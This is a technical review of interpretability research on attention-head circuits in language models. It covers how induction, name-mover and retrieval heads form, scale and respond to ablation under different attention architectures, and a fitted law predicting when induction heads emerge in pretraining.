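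All four types of head appeared at similar token counts across model sizes. Induction heads formed in most models soon after two billion tokens, and successor heads formed at around the same time. Name-mover heads formed between two and eight billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads followed a similar schedule but formed at varying speeds and reached varying strengths. Tigges and colleagues rescaled the scores within each model, so the curves are better evidence of when a function appears than of how strong it is in each model.

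Above a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster. On IOI, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned at about the pace of the 160-million one. Tigges and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how early the heads can form, whatever the model's size. They also connect the result to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them. All Pythia models have the same training data, so under this theory they should learn common skills at similar times, while models trained on different data might not.

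To compare algorithms, Tigges and colleagues first worked out by path patching how Pythia-160M performs the IOI task at the end of training. The steps largely match those in GPT-2 small, from induction heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers. For each step, the researchers calculated the share of the effect that comes from heads of the expected type:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the recognised heads}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could influence this step}}$$

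They applied this measure to models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints from after the circuit had formed. They tested every such checkpoint for the smallest of these models and about a third of them for the others. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the output, and the shares for the earlier steps in the circuit were generally above 50%. The algorithm didn't change dramatically in any of the models.

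The threshold for recognising a head was low. A name-mover head, for example, had to copy a name successfully only 10% of the time, far less often than the name movers in GPT-2 small do. Heads also had to affect the logit difference. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but they used the same ones at every checkpoint. A share of 50% also means that the known types may leave much unexplained.

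The models' circuits differ in some details. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the others do. Copy-suppression heads have the same function in GPT-2 small and Pythia but opposite effects on IOI performance. In GPT-2 small they hurt it by lowering the logit of the correct name, while in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of the incorrect name, which occurs more often in the sentence.

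This evidence comes from one model family with a shared architecture and training setup, and from tasks that small models can do. A harder task might allow several solutions, and larger models might learn a different one from small models. Tigges and colleagues make the same point and call for similar tests on other model families and more complex behaviour.

### Depth and number

Even within one model, a function can move from one head to another during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training as head 0 in layer 11 gained more of it. The function therefore moved from the middle of the twelve-layer network to its last layer. Performance stayed stable throughout. A researcher who compared the successor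 head's position in this model with its position in a larger one would have reached different conclusions at different checkpoints.

Tigges and colleagues did not establish how the replacement works. They found that each circuit's components generally overlapped more with those at earlier checkpoints in larger models, and that this overlap fluctuated less. But significant changes could occur even late in training, notably in the gendered-pronoun circuits.

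Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With at most six Pythia sizes in this range, only the greater-than correlation is clearly stronger than chance might produce. Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as more heads doing the same thing, rather than each head becoming more specialised. They found no clear pattern in circuit size during training; it could remain stable or fluctuate widely.

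The retrieval-head results are compatible with this, since a roughly constant share of heads means a larger absolute number in models with more heads. But the number of consistently active heads does not depend on model size alone. In the version of Llama-2-7B with extended context, Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that were active in every test, compared with 36 in a version of Yi-6B. The counterpart of a single head from a small model is therefore likely to be a group of heads, possibly in other layers.

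### A test on 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads (80 layers with 64 heads each). They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of factual knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, using only six topics on which it did particularly well.

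Smaller models cannot do this task. Across the whole benchmark, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the level of guessing. The 7-billion model scored 32% when Lieberum and colleagues graded it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter. The study therefore tests whether the methods carry over to a large model more than whether particular small-model heads do.

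Three methods did carry over: measuring each component's direct contribution to the logits, inspecting attention patterns and activation patching. The first takes little compute even in a model of this size, because one run gives the contributions of all components. Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, that supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. When they inserted the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model's answers mostly switched to the letter that was correct for the first question.

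The 32 heads fall roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. A second group attends about equally to all four letters, a third mostly to one fixed letter, and a fourth to the last few tokens, where it may amplify information that is already present. "Content gatherer" heads in earlier layers attend to the text of the right answer and carry information about it to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to form their queries.

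This arrangement resembles the link between S-inhibition and name-mover heads in the IOI circuit, but its heads come relatively earlier in the model. The main content gatherer is in layer 24 of 80, about a third of the way through, and the strongest correct letter head is in layer 40, about halfway. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are about two-thirds of the way through and the name-mover heads over three-quarters. The tasks differ, so the comparison does not show that these are the same kinds of heads.

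Lieberum and colleagues also studied what information the correct letter heads match on. They found that three dimensions were enough to represent the relevant variation in the queries and keys, with no loss of performance on the original questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode something like "the nth item in a list", and tested this by altering the prompts. Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introductory sentence had little effect. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads appear to use both an item's position and something specific to the usual letters.

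Chinchilla itself did poorly when the labels were numbers, and the heads gave those labels almost no attention. This shows a limit of the mechanism but provides little evidence about the proposed explanation, since there was no good performance to explain.

The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects when patched. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but suspected that later components might reduce overconfidence in the answers. They describe their results overall as relatively noisy and at times contradictory. They found largely the same heads on a synthetic task that needed no factual knowledge, which is some evidence that the circuit is used for multiple-choice questions in general.

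### The gap to current models

Chinchilla is the largest model in any of these studies. The successor-head results stop at 12 billion parameters. The Pythia circuits stop at 2.8 billion because Tigges and colleagues worked with eight GPUs and left out the two largest models to save compute. The trillion-parameter open models of 2026 are about 14 times the size of Chinchilla and more than 350 times the size of the largest Pythia model with an IOI circuit.

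Parameter counts can exaggerate the difference between large and small models. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters are in additional MLPs, so the number of heads need not grow in proportion. Mixtral's inherited retrieval heads suggest that adding experts can preserve at least this function. But Mixtral has far fewer than a trillion parameters and probably started from a model that already had those heads, so it is weak evidence about very large mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch.

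Some tests could be applied to large models without a full circuit analysis. The successor score can be computed from the weights alone, and the retrieval score from attention patterns and the model's output. Either could show whether a type of head recurs. Showing that the heads work together in the same way takes much more work. Lieberum and colleagues identified and classified components by hand, and they covered mainly the final part of one circuit, for a task with four possible answers.

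## Do findings survive a change of architecture?

Researchers identified most of the known head types in GPT-2 and similar models, where every head has its own queries, keys and values. In many current models, several heads share keys and values, while others replace most of their attention with a mechanism that uses less compute and keeps no separate record of each token. Heads that retrieve information from earlier text also occur in these newer designs. The evidence that sharing keys and values makes a model's circuits simpler is much weaker.

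### Shared keys and values

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. Grouped-query attention (GQA) shrinks this store by letting several query heads use one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ query heads. Query head $i$, counting from 0, uses key-value head $g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$. At position $t$ it computes

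$$\text{head}_i(x)_t = W_O^{i} \sum_{s \le t} A^{i}_{ts}\, v^{g}_s, \qquad A^{i}_{ts} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q^{i}_t \cdot k^{g}_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Each layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so $r = 7$. Query heads 0 to 6 share the first key-value head, heads 7 to 13 share the second, and so on. The seven heads in a group use the same keys and values, but each has its own queries and output matrix, so they can attend to different positions and write different things to the residual stream.

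This complicates ablation. Setting one query head's output to zero removes only that head. Setting a key-value head's values to zero removes all seven query heads that share it, because they then average only zero vectors. Setting its keys to zero makes all matching scores equal, so the seven heads spread their attention evenly. Removing a head's values has the same effect as removing its output if each head has its own keys and values, but not in a GQA model, where query heads share them.

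### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which have separate keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. The tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated random sequence (induction) and recalling simple facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and removed them in that order until 80% of the model's performance was gone. The number of removals was as follows, with factual recall measured on facts that all three models of a family knew:

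| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 (8 in the text) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. If so, most large models might be easier to analyze than researchers have assumed, since they now share keys and values in some way.

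The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of GQA. The factual-recall tests differed too, because Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions, and each family had its own set of shared facts, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. The choice of facts can greatly affect the result. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts but only 4 on the larger set of facts that it knew itself.

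The removals may not be comparable either. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five heads that matter most for IOI are neighbours in a single key-value group, and Venkatesh explains that ablating a key-value head removes the whole group. One removal in Qwen2.5 therefore probably disabled six or seven query heads. If we count query heads, IOI takes six or seven in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia, which reverses the result. On induction, the six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have disabled up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Only the gap in factual recall is too large to be explained this way.

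The IOI results also start from a weak baseline. The Pythia models' logit differences were between 0.29 and 0.55, so the right name was 1.3 to 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one. The ratio was 1.5 to 3.9 in the Qwen2.5 models and about 35 in GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' sentences. A small preference is easy to destroy, so losing it is weak evidence of where a circuit is. The induction test has a different problem. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on it, and Venkatesh concludes that the model has no working induction heads, but Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its IOI circuit.

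The paper also gives two figures for how many heads must be removed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight in the text and one in the table. The figure of eight supports Venkatesh's claim of a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, the number did not change between those sizes, and only the location of the most important head did, from layer 4 to layer 0.

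### A circuit or a general dependency?

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the decisive head is in layer 0 for both IOI and factual recall. Within each model, it is also in the same key-value group for both tasks. A layer-0 head works directly on the token embeddings, and every later layer can use its output. If one group of heads is essential both for choosing between two names and for recalling a capital city, it may supply something the model needs for almost any task.

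As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. This does not establish whether the model's other abilities survive the loss of the layer-0 group, and Venkatesh did not report a test of this.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how the loss on ordinary text can distinguish a fairly specific effect from general damage when task accuracy alone cannot. In a model with 16 heads in layer 0, removing four selected heads cut task accuracy from 84% to 15% but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing all 16 heads cut accuracy to a similar 13% and raised the loss to 3.96.

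Early heads can also dominate such rankings in models without GQA. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much removing them hurt the model's ability to copy a repeated word sequence. Four of the top five were in layers 0 and 1. Removing these heads did far more damage than removing others from the same layers. But in a rerun with 500 examples, Huang found no reliable evidence that the damage was specific to copying when compared with the effect on an unrelated arithmetic task.

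Replacing an early component, as well as removing it, can show what it contributes. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied models that look up a word in a short dictionary in the prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing the contribution of the first three layers' linear attention, a cheaper alternative to softmax attention, reduced accuracy from 100% to about 1%. Replacing this block with a linear map that processes each token separately, and so cannot move information between positions, restored accuracy to 100%. Retrieval therefore needed the block only to re-encode each token. With the replacement, however, the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

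The same substitution could be tested in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a token-by-token map restored both IOI and factual recall, the layer-0 group would be a general dependency for these tasks, not the place where the model works out the answers. Venkatesh found the same heads at the top for easy and hard facts, and presents this stability as useful for safety monitoring. A general dependency would also explain that result, because a component that every input needs will look stable whatever the task.

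### Training runs that would decide the matter

Venkatesh notes that training matched models with and without GQA could isolate its effect. The models would need the same data in the same order, the same tokenizer and the same depth. Each could have 28 query heads per layer, with 28 key-value heads in one model, 4 in another and 1 in a third. Fewer key-value heads mean fewer parameters, so a second set of runs should enlarge the MLPs to make up the difference. Each version would need several random seeds, because the placement of heads varies between seeds even within one design.

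The ablations would have to match as well. Researchers could remove single query heads in every model, and then groups of seven. In the model without sharing, they should test both the group of the seven most important heads in a layer and groups of seven arbitrary heads. After each removal, they should also measure loss on ordinary text and performance on unrelated tasks. If GQA concentrates circuits, the number of query heads that must be removed to break a task should fall as sharing increases, across seeds and without a matching rise in general damage. If the number falls only when researchers remove whole key-value groups, the apparent concentration comes from the method of removal.

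A version that needs less compute would take one trained model, merge its keys and values into groups, and continue training it alongside an unmerged copy. The two copies would share most of their training history, but both would inherit heads that formed without shared keys and values.

### Compressed keys and values

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves memory in another way. The layer compresses the residual stream at each position into one short vector $c_s = W_C x_s$ and stores this vector in place of full keys and values. Each head $i$ has its own matrices for expanding it:

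$$k^i_s = U_K^i c_s, \qquad v^i_s = U_V^i c_s$$

The full design also adds a small key for word position, which all heads share. Each head has its own QK and OV circuits, and a researcher can remove its values without changing those of other heads. But all heads in the layer share the compressed vector, so none can use information that $W_C$ discards, and changing one direction in $c_s$ can affect all of them. An experiment on the vector therefore tests the whole layer, much as an experiment on a key-value head tests its group. The claims about GQA circuits do not automatically carry over, because the heads share different things in the two designs.

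### Softmax and linear heads in one model

Hybrid models keep softmax attention in some places and use linear attention or a related recurrent mechanism in the rest. A linear-attention head also has queries, keys and values, but it adds each key-value pair to a matrix $S$ of fixed size and reads from that matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{s \le t} (k_s \cdot q_t)\, v_s$$

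A linear attention head computes a sum that resembles ordinary attention without the softmax. Its weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so a measure such as the prefix-matching score no longer has a fixed scale. Stored items also interfere with each other, because the matrix that holds them does not grow with the text. Gated DeltaNet, a common variant, reduces this interference by letting old content fade and by partly erasing what it holds under a key before writing a new value there. Ablation and patching still work, since a linear head has an output like any other head.

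Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, mix the two kinds of head within a single layer. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a GQA model with 448 query heads, and patched each query head's output separately on tasks that require finding a fact in a long text. Only 29 heads, about 6.5%, passed their threshold for being critical, and these were scattered over many layers. The share is close to the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found with a different measure. Tan and colleagues then kept softmax attention in a quarter of the heads, converted the others to Gated DeltaNet and retrained the model. They compared five ways of choosing the quarter, with these average accuracies on finding a single fact:

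| Heads that kept softmax attention | 16,000–32,000 tokens | 64,000–256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| Most important within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| Most important across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

The results only partly support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the head is a better unit than the layer for dividing work between the two mechanisms. On the longest texts, choosing the most important heads within each layer was no better than choosing heads at random. The large gain came when the number of softmax heads could differ between layers. A fairer test of the head as a unit would keep the best version's number of softmax heads in each layer but pick the heads at random. Tan and colleagues also measured the heads' roles in the original model,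 and retraining may have changed those roles.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, used a similar approach with state space models (SSMs), which also compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. They ranked the query heads of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B by removing each one in turn and measuring performance on a retrieval task. When they converted every head to a recurrent one and retrained the models, average scores on retrieval-heavy benchmarks were about half those of the originals. Keeping the top ten attention heads raised this to 95% of the original score for Llama and 96% for Qwen. Retrieval in these GQA models thus depends on a small group of heads, whereas Venkatesh found a single decisive head for other tasks in models including Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the finished hybrids, attention maps showed the retrieval pattern mainly in the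 retained attention heads.

Models that were hybrids from the start show a similar division of labour. An earlier study by the same team, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), removed heads one at a time in several model families. In Zamba2, a hybrid with a few shared attention layers, the heads that mattered most for retrieval clustered around those layers. In SSM-based models, retrieval was spread over more heads, each with a weaker effect.

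Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba, two other hybrid models, and retrieval fell to zero. In Jamba, keeping about 15% of the heads active preserved nearly perfect retrieval and lowered the MMLU score by six points, compared with 42 points when they removed all attention. They selected the heads with the most focused attention as the model ran, so the set of active heads could vary. They conclude that the SSM layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

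That conclusion is too strong for hybrids in general. Removing attention shows that retrieval needs it, but not that attention is sufficient. In the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 hybrids, Zeng and colleagues found that linear attention helps construct the query that a later softmax layer uses to search the text. In Qwen3.5-9B, they took the output of one block of three linear-attention layers on one prompt and inserted it at the last position of a second prompt, which asked for a different dictionary entry. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. No single layer of the block had this effect. A retrieval head in such a model still does the lookup, but its QK circuit depends on a search target that several linear layers jointly compute.

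This function also carried over between different recurrent mechanisms. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding block in Granite4.0-1B (Mamba-2) with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet). They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal vectors but didn't change either model's weights. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the block and 28% when they inserted the Qwen block with its linear attention switched off. The task was simple, with eight dictionary entries per prompt, and the transfer from Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B raised accuracy only from 35% to 46%. Granite4.0-7B splits the function across two blocks with a softmax layer between them, and they had left that layer out.

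## When do induction heads form in pretraining, and can the moment be predicted?

Induction heads form in a short period early in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can now use two settings chosen before training begins to estimate when the heads will form. The estimate fits the small models it was based on well, but nobody has properly tested it on large current models.

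### The phase change

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points in training. They reported that in-context learning improves sharply, induction heads appear, and the loss curve shows a bump, all at the same time, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. They called this the phase change.

They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats before the phase change, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training, both in two-layer models and in one with 13 billion parameters. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.4 means that the right token gets, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Prefix-matching scores rose during the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither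 the bump in the loss curve nor the jump in in-context learning.

Individual predictions also changed as they would if a head had begun to continue repeated pairs of tokens. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which follows two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley".

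Timing alone cannot show that induction heads cause the jump, because something else might form at the same time. Olsson and colleagues therefore removed heads one at a time in models with up to six layers. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues call this strong causal evidence. For small models with MLPs, they consider the evidence strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that these heads account for most of it. The ablations were also partial, because they removed what a head adds to later heads' outputs but preserved its influence on where those heads attend.

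Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the larger models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. Their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is therefore correlational. It also comes from only 14 or 15 snapshots per model, mostly at doubling intervals, compared with 200 evenly spaced ones for each small model. Most of the models saw the same text in the same order, which might have made them change at the same time, although small models trained only on books also went through the phase change. An architectural change that let induction heads form earlier also made in-context learning jump earlier, but this mattered less in larger models. The main alternative explanation they give is that large models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form in the same window and together contribute more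 than induction heads do.

### Dating the change

A score that climbs from near zero to a plateau has no obvious starting date, and researchers have used at least three definitions. In a 2024 study of syntax, Chen and colleagues chose the point where the slope of the curve increases most. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found this too sensitive to small fluctuations and used the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a threshold:

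$$c^* = \min\{c : f(c) > t\}$$

Here $f(c)$ is the score at checkpoint $c$ and $t$ is the threshold. They wanted to know why language models' predictions match human reading times best early in training and less well later. The match usually peaked when specialised heads formed, at about 64 million tokens in GPT-2 models they trained themselves and about 2 billion tokens in Pythia. They also noticed that changing the batch size shifted this timing.

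In the follow-up study, Aoyama and colleagues dated the onset instead. They fitted three straight segments to each model's curve, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. They defined the emergence point as the point where the first two segments meet.

These definitions can give quite different dates for the same model. A threshold marks a later stage than the knot, and its date is always that of a saved checkpoint. In Pythia, a head that crosses the threshold at 1.2 billion tokens gets a date of 2.1 billion, because no checkpoint lies between step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 1,000. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used a sparser set of ten checkpoints per model and first detected induction in Pythia-1B at about 6 billion tokens.

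### A law with two settings

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters from scratch, each on 1 billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences the model processes per weight update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). Each model had 30 checkpoints, most of them in the first 100 million tokens. They left out the models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which no induction heads formed, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35 models.

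A regression on the logarithms of $B$ and $C$ gives the number of updates $U$ before induction heads emerge. Multiplying by the number of tokens per update, $BC$, gives the number of tokens $N$:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = T\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Two calculations show how it works:

- With $B = 16$ and $C = 1024$, $N$ is about $574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9$, or 46 million tokens. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so this takes about 2,800 updates.
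- With $B = 1024$ and $C = 2048$, the settings Aoyama and colleagues give for Pythia, $N$ is about $574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1$, or 820 million tokens. Each update covers about 2.1 million tokens, so this takes about 390 updates.

The second model needs about 18 times as many tokens but only a seventh as many updates. Each update follows the average gradient of its batch. An average over more tokens is less noisy, so the model makes more progress per update, but doubling the tokens less than doubles that progress. According to the law, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%.

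The exponents of $B$ and $C$ clearly differ in the main fit, whereas they would be equal if only the number of tokens per update mattered. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds and fitted the law to those alone, the exponents were closer, at 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size. The general trend is therefore better established than the exact contribution of each setting.

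### How well the law fits

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because both counts contain the factor $BC$, which varies enormously between models and doesn't need to be predicted. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 28 of the models, predicted the number of updates for the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out once. The law accounted for 77% to 93% of the variance in the held-out models.

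The six repeated configurations show where the law deviates from the measured results. The first column of updates below is calculated from the law. The second is an average over three seeds, converted from published values that appear to be base-10 logarithms.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates according to the law | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
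| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16%, so chance does not explain the larger gaps. At larger values, increasing the context length or batch size seems to help less than the law implies. Going from a context of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the updates needed by about 11%, compared with the predicted 35%, and going from a batch of 128 to 512 reduced them by about 16%, compared with the predicted 40%. Aoyama and colleagues expect a similar effect for batch size, since further averaging does little to improve a gradient that is already accurate. A simple power law cannot capture this leveling off, which matters for large models because they train with large batches and long contexts.

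Model size had no detectable effect. Its estimated exponent was −0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.125), an interval wide enough for the number of updates to change by a factor of almost two in either direction from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The data on larger models are also limited, because every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with the same batch and context size. Pythia's early checkpoints are so far apart that moderate differences in timing could go unnoticed.

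The law gives 820 million tokens for Pythia, well below the 2 billion that Aoyama and Wilcox reported, mainly because the two figures describe different moments. The score begins to rise at 820 million tokens and has passed a threshold by 2 billion, at step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the score may have crossed the threshold somewhat earlier. The 820 million figure is also not an independent prediction, since the Pythia models were part of the fit.

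The date also depends on which measure is used. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to the model's accuracy at completing a repeated random sequence. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, this law gives about 9,200 updates (again a calculation), more than three times as many as for the attention pattern. Accuracy improves only once the model ranks the right token first, but that token's average rank among all tokens starts to improve much sooner.

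Olsson and colleagues' small models allow a rough check of the law on models that weren't used to fit it. They processed about 1 million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the batch size was about 128 sequences. For these settings the law gives about 370 million tokens, but the phase change came at roughly 1 to 3 billion. A difference in definitions could explain part of the gap. The learning rate may explain more, because it was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models, whereas it peaked after about 10 million in Aoyama and colleagues' runs.

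The context was also four times longer than any in the fit, and the benefit of longer contexts may eventually reverse. A longer sequence contains more repeated pairs, but the earlier occurrence can be farther away and there are more wrong tokens to attend to. In a 2025 study of a synthetic recall task, Zucchet and colleagues found that longer contexts delayed the change. Aoyama and colleagues saw a possible delay at their longest contexts but could not confirm the cause. If the cause is the harder search, their law holds only for contexts short enough that the extra repetitions outweigh it.

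### Repeated word pairs

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads form, while the training text affects whether they form and how strong they become. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on selections of natural text, varying the proportion of sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but had no significant effect on the onset. When only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

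They then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four are followed by the same token as before (A by B, and E by F), so the reliability is 0.5.

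To control both values, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real text, with the chosen frequency and reliability imposed on the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination, and found a fairly sharp boundary between those with induction heads and those without. Their fitted curve for it is

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

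At a frequency of 0.1, the curve requires a reliability of about 0.37. At 0.01 it requires 0.89, and at 0.5 only 0.20. These values are calculated from the curve, which marks where the fitted model expects a best prefix-matching score of one half, and weaker heads can form just below it. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although the number of repeated pairs is the same. A rule that works 30% of the time is evidently worth learning even if the model can rarely use it, but one that works 10% of the time is not.

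The boundary does not transfer directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of only 0.07. At that frequency, the curve would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet induction heads did form in models trained on such sequences. Averages may be the wrong measure, since reliability varies widely between sequences of real text, and some pairs, such as the parts of a name, probably repeat far more reliably than others. The artificial text used one rate for all tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues say they do not know how realistic this is. A developer could not use the curve to decide from a corpus's average statistics whether induction heads will form.

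In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the statistics of real text with nine invented token distributions. When repetition was rare and unreliable, no induction heads formed with any of them. Near the boundary, heads formed only when the data resembled language in all three of these ways: each token depended on the one before, tokens fell into categories with similar behaviour, and a few tokens were very common while most were rare. With heavy repetition, only the dependence on the previous token was necessary, as measured by the prefix-matching score. But some models trained without that dependence still had heads that raised the logit of the right token, which the researchers could not explain. These heads may use a different mechanism that the prefix-matching score does not detect.

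The abrupt change does not seem to need a sudden supply of suitable text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to an induction head and found them spread evenly across the run. When the researchers inserted these influential samples between steps 1,400 and 1,500, they strengthened the head more than random samples did, whether they came from before, during or after the rise. The head kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. This is consistent with a law that depends on the amount of training, as long as the text contains enough repetition.

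### Other heads and missing checkpoints

The law has no term for the learning rate, the tokenizer or the training data. Aoyama and colleagues used one peak learning rate for all their own models, so their runs cannot be used to measure its effect. They also assume a constant batch size, but developers may increase it during training, as Olsson and colleagues did for their two largest models. The law also does not describe how strong the heads become. With larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer updates but were weaker after 1 billion tokens. An earlier onset did not always mean a better model. Increasing the batch from 4 to 64 sequences lowered the final loss, but increasing it further raised the loss, probably because a fixed number of tokens then allowed too few updates.

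Other types of head would need at least their own constants. In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads formed up to several billion tokens after induction heads, even with the same batch and context size. Batch size shifts the timing of attention patterns that follow grammatical structure in a similar way, which suggests that a law of the same form might work for them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tracked the emergence of retrieval heads through 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, but checkpoints from a single model cannot show how the timing depends on batch or context size.

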